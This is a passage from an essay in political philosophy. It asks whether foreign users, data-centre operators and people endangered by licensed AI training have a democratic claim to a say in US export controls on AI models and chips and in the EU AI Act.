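Abizadeh does not face this difficulty, because people who wilfully break American export controls can go to prison. Anthropic's leaders therefore faced a threat of physical force, whatever options they had left. Hayek's argument would not help Commerce either, since he was defending general laws that people know about in advance, and this letter applied to one company and took effect immediately.

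The harder choice is whether the all-subjected principle covers only an order's addressees or its targets too. If only addressees count, then only an American company and the people who run it had a claim to a say in the June order. They were already in a good position to argue with the government, and the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to terms. The foreigners the government meant to exclude had no claim. If targets count too, the principle includes every foreign national, because Commerce's restriction did not depend on whether someone had used Fable 5 or even heard of it.

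The best reason for including targets is that a state could otherwise escape its obligations by acting through other people. Suppose a state wants to keep a religious minority from owning land. It could forbid them to buy it, or forbid everyone else to sell it to them. Only sellers face punishment under the second law, but the minority is clearly subject to it too. States do something similar when they fine airlines for carrying passengers without visas. The passenger never meets an official of the country she was trying to reach, because an airline clerk turns her away in her own city. Her claim to a say in that country's border law can't plausibly disappear because an airline enforced it.

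But in both cases, the state also has other power over the person it excludes. The minority is subject to its laws and police. If the passenger got past the clerk, border guards could stop her or lock her up. If one of Legion's developers in Canada had kept his access to Fable 5, American officials could have penalised Anthropic, but the order contained no threat against him.

### Foreign staff, foreign users and Americans

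An Indian engineer who works for Anthropic in San Francisco, for example, may have lived under American law for years without a vote. The order applied to her because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). If subjection means living under an authority, she has a claim to a say in the order because she has a claim to a say in American law generally. She does not have to show that losing access to a model was itself coercion.

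The legal-duty account gives a stranger result, because the company had the duty to block foreigners but could only act through its staff. If the engineer managed user accounts, her job might have included blocking foreign users, herself among them. An American colleague who did the same work would have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. She can object to this difference in treatment even if nobody coerced her. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but they had no right to the exemption and had to wait for him to grant it.

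Legion's developers in Canada had none of the engineer's ties to the United States. They had no duty under the order and did not live under American authority, so only the coercion account could make them subject to the order. Abizadeh's broadest condition for a coercive act seems to fit their case. It requires that the state act intentionally and that the normal effect be to take away in advance a person's chance to do something she could otherwise have done. The developers could use Fable 5 on Friday afternoon but not on Saturday, and the order's purpose was to keep foreigners from using it.

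But Abizadeh says only that this condition is necessary for coercion, not that it is sufficient. Physical force would be sufficient, but locking an account involves none, and he leaves open whether anything less would also be sufficient.

Abizadeh thinks a person can be subject to coercion without knowing it. A threat has to reach the person threatened, but a government can also authorise its agents in a secret directive to use force against someone, and she is then subject to coercion because officials stand ready to act against her. So on his view it does not matter that Commerce never told the developers anything. Someone a rule does not address can also be subject to coercion, provided that the state is prepared to use force on her, but the June order authorised no force against users abroad.

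A supporter of the principle could drop this proviso and say that a state coerces anyone whose options it deliberately removes. But then a country that stopped its farmers exporting grain during a shortage would coerce every foreign buyer, and a ban on exporting chips would coerce every foreign data centre operator who wanted them. Most people would think that the country restricting grain exports owes its foreign buyers some consideration, and perhaps food aid, but not a vote on the restriction. Many supporters also adopted the principle to avoid the all-affected principle, and without the proviso the two would differ much less.

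American users lost the same models at the same moment, so losing access cannot by itself explain why foreigners might have a special complaint. But Commerce intended to cut off the foreigners, while the Americans' loss was a by-product that it could have avoided by giving Anthropic time to build a nationality check. This difference seems to matter, even if it doesn't make one group coerced and the other not. If independence means not being subjected to someone else's will, it makes some difference that the government had decided what the foreigners could use but wasn't trying to decide that for the Americans.

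The Americans' loss may have helped the foreigners, because it gave American voters and firms a reason to want the order lifted. The one customer who sued was an American company with staff abroad. If Anthropic could have separated its users by nationality, American voters would have lost very little, and the order might well have lasted longer. This is a guess, since Commerce said it withdrew the controls because the security risk had changed. But it suggests that outsiders should worry about better nationality checks, which would make a future order less disruptive and politically easier to keep in place.

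The order may also have protected people abroad. If someone had used Fable 5 to break into foreign hospitals or power companies, patients and residents there would have suffered, whether or not they had ever used the model. These people have no claim under any of the accounts of subjection, but they do under the all-affected principle if Bengtson is right that gains count as much as losses. They might have voted to keep the controls while Legion's developers voted to lift them, so there was no single foreign interest for Commerce to consider.

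It is uncertain how much the order protected them. If other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, the order did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic also said that people who defend computer systems use such abilities every day, so the order may have taken a useful tool from staff protecting foreign hospitals. When Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, Anthropic said it had approval to provide Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Similar organisations abroad, such as a power company in Canada or Germany, still had to wait.

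### Does dependence make the loss more like coercion?

Cutting someone off from a service doesn't coerce her just because she can't do without it, though it may seem closer to coercion than cutting her off from a convenience. Legion called its loss of Fable 5 existential, but it would have been just as dependent on Fable 5 if a landslide had taken it away.

A foreign user's dependence matters on Miller's view because he accepts that prevention comes closer to coercion as it closes more options. He agrees with Abizadeh that the state owes a democratic justification to anyone whom prevention leaves without an adequate range of valuable options. So Miller cannot dismiss every foreign user's claim merely because the state gave them no orders. If a hospital abroad could treat a disease only with an American model, cutting off the hospital might leave some patients without adequate options.

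Probably very few users were in that position in June. The models were new, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and people could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's models. Legion wrote its description of the harm for a court, and it was still in business when it dropped the suit. Autonomy also belongs to people, so a firm's survival is a poor measure of it. A developer who has to use the second-best tool for three weeks may be frustrated, and his employer may lose customers, but he can still run his own life. This reasoning would not apply to a permanent ban on every leading American model.

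On Abizadeh's view, dependence matters because it gives a state something to threaten people with. Jane's original threat was harmless because Peter could easily eat without her. If Peter can't feed himself and Jane is his only carer, he will go hungry at a Thai restaurant if she refuses to come, and she can use this to control what he does. In a note to his 2008 article, Abizadeh says he would defend treating some threats as coercive even without physical force. To count as coercive, the threatened consequence must either leave the person with an inadequate range of options or remove an option that is fundamental to her projects or plans.

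This still requires a threat, and Commerce made none to foreign users in June, since it did not tell them to change their behaviour or lose the models. They could do nothing to keep their access short of becoming American or getting Anthropic a licence. Suppose instead that the United States told foreign hospitals they would lose a diagnostic model unless they stopped buying Chinese scanners. A hospital that could not work without the model would be under a coercive threat, even though no American official would use physical force against its staff. Someone who used a model to plan holidays, and was told she would lose it unless she gave up her Chinese phone, would not be under a coercive threat, because she could easily manage without the model.

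The June order made a threat of this kind more believable, which matters because Abizadeh's conditions require the person threatened to believe the threat. The order showed that the United States could remove a leading model worldwide in one evening. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked who could say the government wouldn't do the same to another company, like OpenAI. Business Today reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* that the order strengthened calls in India for home-built models and less dependence on foreign providers.

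People who prepare in this way are changing their plans because of American power, but the United States has not demanded anything from them. Their position fits the republican idea of domination better than it fits coercion.

### What would settle the question

Whether a foreign user who is cut off is coerced depends partly on how the state writes and enforces its rule. If an order also threatened to imprison foreign nationals who used false papers or a friend's account to get around it, the state would be threatening the users themselves with force. On Abizadeh's account, they would be subject to coercion if they believed the threat, much like the foreign companies covered by the Helms–Burton Act. A government could avoid this by penalising only the company, although the effect on most users would be the same.

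Whether the June order coerced users abroad depends on what independence means. If it means that nobody else may use or threaten a person's body for their own ends, which is how Abizadeh sometimes explains the wrong of coercion, the order did not coerce them. If it means that nobody else may deliberately decide which options a person has, the order did coerce them, but almost every export ban also coerces people abroad.

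We can test these views with a case that involves no force, no threat and hardly any loss. Suppose a state orders its only map company to block users from a neighbouring country, purely out of spite. The neighbours can use other maps that are nearly as good. The state has treated them badly, and they can reasonably demand that it stop. But it seems a stretch to say they should have had a vote on the order, or that having one would put things right. If that is right, deliberately closing an option to someone can wrong her without giving her a claim to take part in the decision. The narrower view then looks more plausible, and Legion's developers in Canada were probably not coerced in the sense that would entitle them to a vote.

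The United States still owed the foreign users it cut off a justification by reasons, which Miller requires for prevention too. The reasons it gave did not match what it did. A risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might obtain a model explains restricting people with ties to those bodies. It doesn't explain why a Canadian developer had to lose access while an American in the same town could in principle keep it, since either could pass on the model's output. Commerce may have had good reason to keep the jailbreak secret, because publishing it could have helped attackers. But it could have explained why it was treating allies' citizens as a risk without describing the technique.

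## Are foreign firms subject to a rule they could avoid?

In June 2026 the United States gave foreign users no orders, but in November it made a rule that places duties on foreign companies that run data centres abroad on American chips. The EU's AI Act places duties on foreign companies that sell AI models in Europe. If these companies complained that they had no vote on the rules, either regulator could reply that nobody made them buy American chips or sell to Europeans.

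That answer assumes a rule binds only those who choose to come under it. Robert Goodin thinks some laws already bind everyone on earth.

### Goodin's worldwide demos

Many democrats prefer the all-subjected principle because it seems to keep the electorate to a manageable size. Goodin argued in 2016 that it no longer does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it.
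2. A person is subject to a law if it gives her a legal duty, even if she never thinks of breaking it.
3. States give some legal duties to people abroad, and for a few crimes they give them to everyone.
4. So nearly everyone is subject to some of the laws of many states.
5. So each of those states owes nearly everyone a vote on those laws.

The third step is a claim about existing law. International lawyers generally accept that a state may, in some circumstances, make rules for its own nationals abroad, for foreigners who harm its nationals, and for anyone who threatens its security. Many states also claim the power to punish piracy, genocide or torture committed by anyone, anywhere.

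Article 2 of the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Goodin and Arrhenius describe a wide reading of conditional laws, on which everyone in the world has a conditional duty under the Act, so even a Brazilian farmer would be entitled to vote on it. Goodin's conclusion depends on something like this reading. On the narrow reading, only the companies that sell models in Europe have the duty.

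Ludvig Beckman also defines subjection as having a legal duty, so he has particular reason to resist the argument. He replies that a state cannot subject people to its authority simply by writing a law that covers them. He points out that when states claim power over crimes committed anywhere, they often attach conditions, such as the suspect being in the country.

Beckman's main objection draws on Raz's view that a legal system claims its rules exclude other reasons people might act on, including the rules of a rival authority. Nearly every country forbids murder, so on Goodin's view a woman in Chile would be subject to about two hundred legal systems, each claiming that its rules exclude those of the others. Beckman thinks this is incoherent because only one system that makes such a claim can bind her.

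Beckman thinks that whether a person is subject to a state's authority depends on institutions. Somebody has to determine what the law requires of that person, and a state's courts and officials can do this conclusively only where no other state can overrule them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad. But a state may not enforce those rules on another state's territory without permission, and the other state may refuse to recognise them. For example, the Netherlands passed a law in 2015 to stop recognising foreign marriages that involve minors, even if they are valid where the couple married. Beckman concludes that no state can subject anyone outside its territory to its authority.

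This conclusion seems premature. Two states can each claim final authority over the same company, although at most one can have it. Since Beckman defines subjection partly by the authority a state claims, there is no obvious reason why the company could not be subject to both. It could get planning permission from one and an export licence from the other without contradiction.

Companies also sometimes follow a foreign rule that their own government has told them to ignore. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project in Iran anyway. The company had explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. Beckman can say that Total gave in to American power and was never under American authority, but then his account excludes the kind of case that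 outsiders complain about.

The legal scholar Samantha Besson takes a position between the two. According to the international lawyer Cedric Ryngaert, she thinks a state has jurisdiction over people only if it has effective power and overall control, and also gives them reasons for action and calls on them to comply. Being affected is not enough for her. On this account, a state's instruction to a foreign company could help make the company subject to it, but only if the state also had enough control over the company.

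### The chip rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of these chips as the United States tightened its rules on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, then wrote a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

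BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 1 December, another law firm's briefing, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), still gave 19 November as the effective date. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* gave a start date 90 days after publication, probably by confusing it with a deadline for existing data centres. The rule is "interim final", so it applies while BIS takes comments and decides whether to revise it.

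The BIS rule requires a licence to knowingly send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work across several linked sites, because BIS counts them together.

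The seller has to find out how the foreign data centre's operator checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, as Holland & Knight explain. The checks can extend to a customer's own customers, so they would also cover a German company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

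The rule also applies to chips after their sale. If an operator abroad starts to provide computing power above the threshold to a listed company, it must get permission from BIS, even if it took no part in the original purchase. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster.

Separately, the rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach someone they were not meant for. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among certain approved parties. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries,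 according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

A data centre in Malaysia is therefore more like Anthropic in June than like Anthropic's foreign users, because the United States tells it what it must do, though the targets are the Chinese companies that rent its chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to treat providing computing power as a service outside its export rules in its advice, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. So it is uncertain whether American law itself authorises some of these duties.

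### When the home government goes along

Malaysia's trade minister said on 18 November that data centres there should comply with the American rule, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. For Beckman, it would matter whether Malaysia had made the rule part of its own law, which a minister's advice does not do. If Malaysia had done so, the operators would be subject to Malaysia, as the Lazylanders are to Lazyland when it copies Bureaucracia's traffic law.

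Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its prime minister offered to facilitate American checks on how companies use chips there. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a news report carried by Head Topics, states that Singapore had already worked with the Americans on an inspection of a data-centre company in June 2025. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Ang (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with it to break foreign laws. This arrangement respects the rule that a state may act on another's territory only with permission. But foreign inspectors still check the data centre against rules it has no vote on.

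Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, treats this kind of problem as a wrong to a whole people. He argues that the right to self-determination entitles each people to decide which laws govern it on its own territory, and that a foreign state violates this right when it imposes rules the people has not freely endorsed. He counts European rules on how American companies deploy AI among the violations. In his view, a state may still apply rules that the other people has accepted, for instance in a treaty, and may regulate its own nationals abroad as long as they have full political rights at home.

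Most international lawyers are more permissive and think a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect on its territory or threatens its security. The United States would defend the chip rule on security grounds. Criddle accepts that such threats can be serious but thinks states have other strong ways to respond to them.

For Criddle, then, it matters a great deal whether Malaysia and Singapore agreed freely. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule directs the Commerce Department to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that responses may include restricting those countries' exports to the United States. A government that cooperates partly to avoid such measures may still be acting in its people's interest, but its cooperation is weak evidence that they endorse the rule. Criddle's approach has a different limitation if the government is a dictatorship, because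 its signature on a treaty may be poor evidence of what its people accept.

### A threat or an offer?

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off. Nozick, who drew roughly this distinction, saw that the difficulty lies in what "otherwise" means. In his example, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what he is entitled to, which is never to be beaten. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the relevant one may be whichever the person facing the proposal prefers.

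Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company has these options:

| What the company does | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Uses American chips and serves a large Chinese customer | 100 |
| Uses American chips and gives up that customer | 60 |
| Does without American chips | 20 |

Unless BIS grants a licence, the rule removes the first option and leaves the company to choose between 60 and 20, whichever baseline is used. If the baseline is 100, the company loses whatever it does, so the condition is a threat. If the baseline is 20, because the company never had a claim to American chips, getting them on conditions is a gain of 40, so the condition is an offer.

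BIS disputes the higher baseline. A 2023 rule already required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now holds that the rule always covered data centres that gave more than half of their computing power to such a company, and it advises anyone who broke the rule to report the violation. If BIS is right, some operators never had a lawful profit of 100 to lose. But its reading also makes it harder to argue that those operators could have avoided the rule, because they signed their contracts before BIS announced this reading.

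A defender of the United States can argue for the lower baseline without relying on the 2023 rule. Foreigners have no right to American chips. If the United States may ban their export entirely, it seems it may also allow exports on conditions, which leaves foreign buyers better off than a ban would.

Blackmail is a reason to doubt this argument. Someone who learns a politician's secret may be free to publish it or keep quiet, but he may not demand money for his silence. So a right to withhold something does not always include a right to set conditions for providing it. The chips also belong to Nvidia, which wants to sell them, and the government is only offering not to punish Nvidia for doing so. This is a bit like blocking a shop's door and offering to step aside for a customer who agrees to your terms.

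But the person at the door has no authority over the shop, whereas the United States has authority over Nvidia. Every government restricts what its own companies may sell, and a foreign buyer can hardly insist that Nvidia remain unregulated. For unsold chips, the lower baseline therefore seems reasonable, and the condition looks like an offer. A buyer can also see what it is agreeing to. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the seller must now warn the buyer that it will need permission before switching to a restricted use.

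The condition looks much more like a threat when it applies to chips that a company bought in 2024 and has already installed. The company owns these chips, and it could expect to use them for any customer the law then seemed to allow. Its expectations and what it was plausibly entitled to both support the higher baseline. American export law has long claimed to apply to goods after their sale, so buyers arguably knew the risk, but knowing that a foreign government may change its rules is not the same as agreeing in advance to whatever it decides.

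### Is refusing a real option?

An offer can still be very hard to refuse. Doing without American chips would cost the Malaysian company 40 a year, which might bankrupt it. If it could use Chinese chips instead and earn 50, refusing the offer would cost it only 10, and it could seriously consider doing so.

The United States has made that alternative riskier. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, anywhere in the world might breach American export controls. Those controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps that provision's worldwide scope. If such measures reduce what the company could earn with other chips from 50 to 20, refusing the American offer costs it four times as much.

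The philosopher David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that an offer can be coercive if the person making it also keeps the other party from an alternative she would prefer. This helps distinguish dependence that a state creates from dependence that already exists. If nobody else can make good chips, the United States does not coerce a foreign company by offering to supply them. If the United States closes off other suppliers and then sets terms for its own chips, it is partly responsible for the company's lack of choice. Even then, the offer would not meet Zimmerman's test if the company preferred American chips on American terms anyway, because closing off the alternatives would not have changed its choice.

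Companies in the five newly listed countries could also avoid some of the licensing by moving under an American parent. The Straits Times expected Singapore to have two tiers of operator, with strict licensing for local ones and exemptions for American cloud companies. A local owner could in theory sell the business to one of those American companies. The data centre would keep running, but it would be strange to defend the rule on the ground that companies can avoid it by giving up their independence.

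### The price of entering Europe

The AI Act imposes the same duties on French and American laboratories that sell general-purpose models in the EU. They must produce technical documentation, publish a summary of what they trained each model on, and have a policy for complying with European copyright law. They must also test the most capable models for serious risks and try to reduce those risks. Foreign toymakers that sell in Europe must similarly follow European toy-safety law, and few people think this gives them a right to vote there.

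Copyright is harder to treat this way because the condition concerns how the laboratory made the model. Recital 106 of the Act extends the duty to any provider that sells in Europe, wherever it trained its model, so that none gains an advantage from weaker copyright rules elsewhere. Japan, for example, lets companies copy works for training much more freely than the EU does, so a laboratory might train a model there lawfully and still fail the European condition. But recitals only explain a European law and do not bind anyone on their own, so it remains open how far the duty extends to training abroad.

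Ryngaert's *Extraterritorial State Action in the Global Interest* discusses a similar case, the climate rules that the EU applied to foreign airlines using European airports. The EU at first meant to charge for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part outside European airspace. The United States passed a law that let its government forbid American airlines from taking part, and the EU then limited the charge to flights within Europe. Airlines could have avoided the charge by not flying to Europe, but foreign governments did not think this settled whether the EU should set the rule alone.

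Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, which would be 30% of its European revenue if it earned a tenth of its turnover in Europe. The laboratory can avoid this risk by not selling in Europe, but if it does sell there, the maximum fine rises with the revenue it earns elsewhere.

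Staying out of the EU market is not always simple either. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. Suppose a Brazilian company uses AI to read medical scans for a clinic in São Paulo, and the clinic sends one result to a hospital in Lisbon. It would be hard to say the company had chosen to enter the European market. The Act's recitals limit this provision to output that the company intends for use in the EU, which seems right, because a company can avoid a rule only if it can foresee what would make the rule apply.

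On Abizadeh's account, the type of penalty also matters. The Act provides for fines on the company, while under American law people who wilfully break export controls can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. A manager in Malaysia may be safe from American arrest at home but not when he travels. In 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at the request of the United States, on fraud charges connected with sanctions on Iran. Beckman could point out that Canadian officials held her under Canadian law. Even so, an executive who must consider the risk of American prosecution whenever she travels has good reason to see American rules as addressed to her.

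### Who is owed an answer when the addressee is a company?

Both rules impose most of their duties on companies, but autonomy belongs to people. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be a genuine agent, since it forms policies, acts on them and can answer for what it does. They do not infer that it matters morally in the way a person does. They think the standing we give companies should depend on how that standing serves people. That supports giving a company a right to a hearing or an appeal, because the people behind it may have no other effective way to object, but it doesn't support giving the company a vote.

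Moving the claim to a say from the company to its owners would not single out the people who lack a vote, because owners may live anywhere, including in the regulating state. Suppose an American pension fund owns 40% of the Malaysian company, and the other owners are Malaysians with no voice in American law. If owners had a claim to a say in the chip rule, American savers would get a second voice in American law through their shares.

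The legal-duty and coercion accounts point to a different group, the managers who must decide whether to serve a customer and might face prosecution. It would be odd if they were the only outsiders with a claim. A technician who loses her job because the data centre loses its largest customer has more at stake, but nobody has given her a duty or threatened her. The narrow reading of A's compute limit has a similar problem, since it would let the laboratories regulate themselves.

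If American investors bought the whole company and moved its headquarters to Texas, its owners could no longer complain that they had no vote. The technicians and the Malaysian customers would still be as dependent on American decisions as before, with as little influence over them. This suggests that they have a complaint of their own, beyond any share in the company's. The all-affected principle explains that complaint more easily than the all-subjected principle does.

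A state may still have practical reasons to deal with companies. They know how their data centres work, and they can challenge a licensing decision more easily than their users can. But a company will usually argue for its profits, which may conflict with its users' interests. A data centre operator might welcome a rule that burdened it slightly and shut out its competitors. A state that has heard only from the companies it regulates cannot assume that it has heard from the people they employ or serve.

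### The Brussels effect

A European rule can change a product for people who have never been in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Companies often apply European rules worldwide without the EU having to order them to, because Europe is too large a market to leave and keeping separate versions of a product costs too much.

Suppose a laboratory would spend 20 to follow the European rules for European customers alone, plus 50 to maintain a separate version for them, but only 40 to follow the rules everywhere. It would sell one version worldwide, since 40 is less than 70. If a separate version cost only 10 to maintain, the laboratory would sell two versions, for a total cost of 30. If it earned less in Europe than the cheaper option cost, it would leave the European market.

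Training is usually the expensive part of frontier AI to duplicate. A laboratory that leaves certain works out of its training data to satisfy European copyright law will probably not train a second model that includes them for Brazil. Varying an age check or a warning message by country costs much less. So the European rules most likely to spread are those that affect training and testing, and these rules also determine what a model can do.

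Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would probably have a Brussels effect, both through companies' products and other countries copying its rules. The later evidence is mixed. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help providers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. When a signatory assesses a model's risks for the EU, users elsewhere may benefit from what it learns. But several laboratories were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before the Act applied to them, so not all of this benefit is due to the Act.

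Meta has also shown that a company can offer Europe different terms. Its licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in 2025 that others can download and adapt, did not grant rights over the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for holding back such models. Brazilians could therefore build on a model that Europeans could not, which is the opposite of the Brussels effect.

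The chip rule is already likely to have a similar effect on the customers of foreign data centres. The Straits Times reported that data centres in Singapore would have to check who directly or indirectly owns their clients. A Thai university that rents computing power there has no duty under American law and no connection with China, but it may have to answer questions about who controls it before it can run a program. Operators can limit some of the burden by keeping listed customers' computing separate from everyone else's, as Morrison Foerster recommend they consider.

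None of the three accounts of subjection plausibly includes the Thai university or the Brazilian user. The regulating state neither orders nor threatens them, and its rule affects them only through a company's decision. The EU can fairly say that it did not choose the model Brazilians get, though this reply is weaker when the effect is easy to foresee, and weaker still if the EU counts on it. A Brazilian musician may gain from European copyright rules while a Brazilian teacher loses a useful feature, and the all-affected principle gives both a claim to be heard.

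### What would change the answer

Some of the uncertainty about the chip rule is factual. If BIS grants most of the licences that non-American operators ask for, they will keep much of what they had before the condition. If it refuses nearly all of them, the exemption for American companies will start to look like a way to take over a foreign industry. It also matters whether data centres could stay in business with other chips and, if they couldn't, how far American pressure is the reason. For the AI Act, a good test would be a case where a laboratory was fined for training that was lawful where it took place, even though it had offered Europe a different model.

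The baseline can differ from company to company, although choosing it is not a factual matter. A company that buys American chips in 2027, knowing the conditions and having a workable alternative, has little ground for saying that the United States coerced it. Its managers have a better case if the United States has closed off every alternative. The people with the strongest case run a data centre that bought its chips before the rule and must now drop a customer it could lawfully serve when it bought them. They might reasonably claim a say in how American rules treat chips already installed abroad, but that would not entitle them to a say in whom Nvidia may sell to next.

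## When a state permits dangerous training

Suppose state A's licensing office approves a training run that might go wrong and kill people abroad. A doesn't order those people to do anything, threaten them or close off any of their options, but they could die because of its decision.

Permitting dangerous training separates the two principles more sharply than any ban does. A user who loses access to a model, or the operator of a data centre full of American chips, can at least argue that the regulating state has coerced her. Someone endangered by a licensed training run can't point to a rule that coerces her, but her claim under the all-affected principle is about as strong as any could be, because she could lose her life.

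The all-subjected principle also seems to reward the wrong behaviour. Andrić thinks a state can satisfy it by not making laws for outsiders. If A protects foreigners by stopping its chip company from supplying foreign data centres that train recklessly, it may owe the people who run those centres a say. If A endangers foreigners by letting everyone train as they like, it owes nobody abroad a say.

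This follows only if subjection is the sole ground for a say. Andrić states the principle that way, with an "if and only if", but Abizadeh needs only the claim that coercion is one ground. He could agree that the endangered outsider has a claim, though he would need another principle to explain it. Goodin and Arrhenius think the all-affected principle must supplement the all-subjected one anyway, and the need is probably clearest when a state permits dangerous training.

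### A one-in-a-million risk

Suppose the run exposes each of 10 million citizens of A and 1 billion outsiders to a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expected deaths are 10 in A and 1,000 abroad, so about 99% of them are among people who have no vote in A.

The risk to each person is tiny. The decision theorist Ronald Howard called a one-in-a-million chance of death a "micromort", and people accept roughly that risk when they drive a few hundred kilometres. But unlike a driver, who chooses her trip and benefits from it, an outsider doesn't choose A's run and may get nothing from it.

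The expected total also doesn't show whether people's risks are separate or shared. If they are separate, for instance because criminals use the model against a hospital in one place and a water company in another, A can be almost certain that between 900 and 1,100 foreigners will die, although it can't say which ones. If they are shared, there might be a one-in-a-million chance of a single catastrophe that kills everyone exposed, and otherwise nobody dies. Expected deaths are the same, but in this case the run will almost certainly harm no one.

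People may reasonably react differently to the two cases. If the deaths are separate, A could set money aside for the families, and licensing the run looks like a decision to let about a thousand strangers die. If there is a single catastrophe, compensation is useless, and the licence looks more like gambling other people's lives on a very unlikely disaster not happening. Many of the gravest worries about frontier AI are closer to the catastrophe.

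A state that licenses one such run will probably license others. If A's laboratories carry out a hundred a year for ten years, each person's chance of dying rises to about one in a thousand, and expected deaths abroad rise to about a million. An outsider who would not mind one run could still object strongly to the policy. If she has a claim to a say, it is more plausibly a say in how much danger A may license over the years than in each application.

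A's citizens face the same risk per person as everyone else. They would presumably vote on the licence based on whether they thought the danger was worth it, and outsiders want a say on that question too.

### Does a permission rest on force?

A supporter of the all-subjected principle can argue that A subjects outsiders to coercion even when it permits the run, because it uses force, or stands ready to, against anyone who would stop it. In 1923 the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that property law is a system of coercion, because an owner can call on the state to keep everyone else away from what he owns. If a foreigner walked into the data centre to switch off the machines, A's police would remove her by force. If she tried to do it over the internet, A might ask her government to extradite her. A's courts also enforce the contracts that supply the laboratory with chips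 and electricity.

Legal theory offers some support for this reply. Beckman (2022), in *Three Conceptions of Law in Democratic Theory*, points out that legal systems grant permissions, confer powers and create immunities as well as impose duties. Marriage law, for example, lets two people set up a new legal relationship. Suppose A's licence protects the laboratory from lawsuits. A foreigner who could have asked A's courts to stop the training run now can't, so A has changed her legal position without ordering her to do anything. A licence that left her free to sue would not have changed her position in this way.

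Hale's point is too broad because it applies to everything A's property law protects. A's police would also remove a foreigner who broke into a bakery. If that made her subject to A's decision to let the baker bake, everyone in the world would have a claim to a say in every lawful activity in A, dangerous or not.

The police guard doesn't explain her complaint either. Most people whom the run endangers would never consider breaking into a data centre. If the laboratory moved to an island with no government, courts or police, its neighbours would be in at least as much danger as before, and nobody would be coercing them. The reply holds only for the narrower point about immunity from lawsuits, which helps only people who otherwise had a realistic chance of suing.

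Beckman's own proposal widens the principle differently, by counting the rules of companies, clubs and other associations as "law". A laboratory's employees might then have a claim to a say in its rules for testing models. Outsiders whom a badly run test could hurt would still have no such claim, since they are subject to neither the laboratory's rules nor A's.

### Is risk a matter of justice alone?

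One could also reply that A may wrong the people it endangers, but that the wrong has nothing to do with democracy. A man who fires a gun into a crowd ought to stop, and it would be bizarre to tell him that he should have let the crowd vote first. People have a right not to be killed, and A violates that right, or comes close to it, if it licenses a reckless training run. On this view, the all-subjected principle does not apply to the case because it concerns who makes the rules, and outsiders' right not to be killed protects them better than a vote would.

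This is clearly right about some risks. If a training run had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, A could not make it acceptable by winning a referendum.

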